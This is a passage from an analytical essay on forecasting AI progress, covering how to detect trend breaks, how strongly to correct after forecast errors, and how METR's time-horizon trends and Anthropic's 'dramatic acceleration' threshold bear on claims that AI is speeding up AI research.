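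Forecast errors provide a check that doesn't require choosing a period. If a forecaster's medians are sound and the cases are independent, the chance of six misses in a row on the same side is 1 in 32. One AI model can cause several misses, so she should count releases or dates instead of benchmarks.

The forecaster must also decide how much to adjust her next forecast after each error. If she corrects 10% of every error, she will have made up only 41% of a sudden change after five cases. If she corrects 50%, she will have made up 97%, but random noise will move her forecasts about two and a half times as much while nothing is changing. The higher rate makes sense when sudden changes are frequent and large.

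Even a single large forecasting error deserves a written explanation. Zvi reports that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's range for the true figure starts at about 1.3, so his forecast was probably too low but may not have been far off.

An analyst who keeps a dated list of new methods, such as reasoning training, can test for a break at those dates instead of searching the whole series, and can react before the trend alone would reveal one. But laboratories announce new methods constantly, and anyone can find one near a bend in a chart, so she should write down which cue the method ought to affect, and in which direction, before she looks at later results. The list will also be incomplete, since laboratories may use a method for months before announcing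 it.

Forecasters can also agree in advance on what would count as a break. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, plausibly because of AI. The company told prospective investors that it might soon meet this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company already has. She works at METR but took no part in its study. The estimate of 1.9 is just under the threshold of 2, and its interval extends well above and below that threshold, so a definition fixed in advance hasn't prevented disagreement about whether the break has occurred.

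A threshold this high would also detect a change late, since progress could run at 1.8 times the old rate for years without reaching it. Cotra's article illustrates the opposite risk of extrapolating from too little evidence. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation assumes the growth rate will keep rising, based on about one year of faster growth, which is far less evidence than METR has for the growth rate itself.

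When the evidence can't distinguish the trends, a forecaster should report several of them, with a rough probability for each and the result that would tell them apart. Relying only on the long trend risks reacting late to a real change, while relying only on the recent one risks mistaking noise for a change. METR's trends with doubling times of 89 and 196 days take about five months to differ by a factor of two and nearly eleven to differ by a factor of four. A forecaster needs roughly the fourfold gap to tell them apart, because METR's intervals for a single model often extend a factor of two in each direction. Starting from Opus 4.5, even the slower trend passes 16 hours, the longest time horizon METR considers reliable on that suite, before the gap is that wide.
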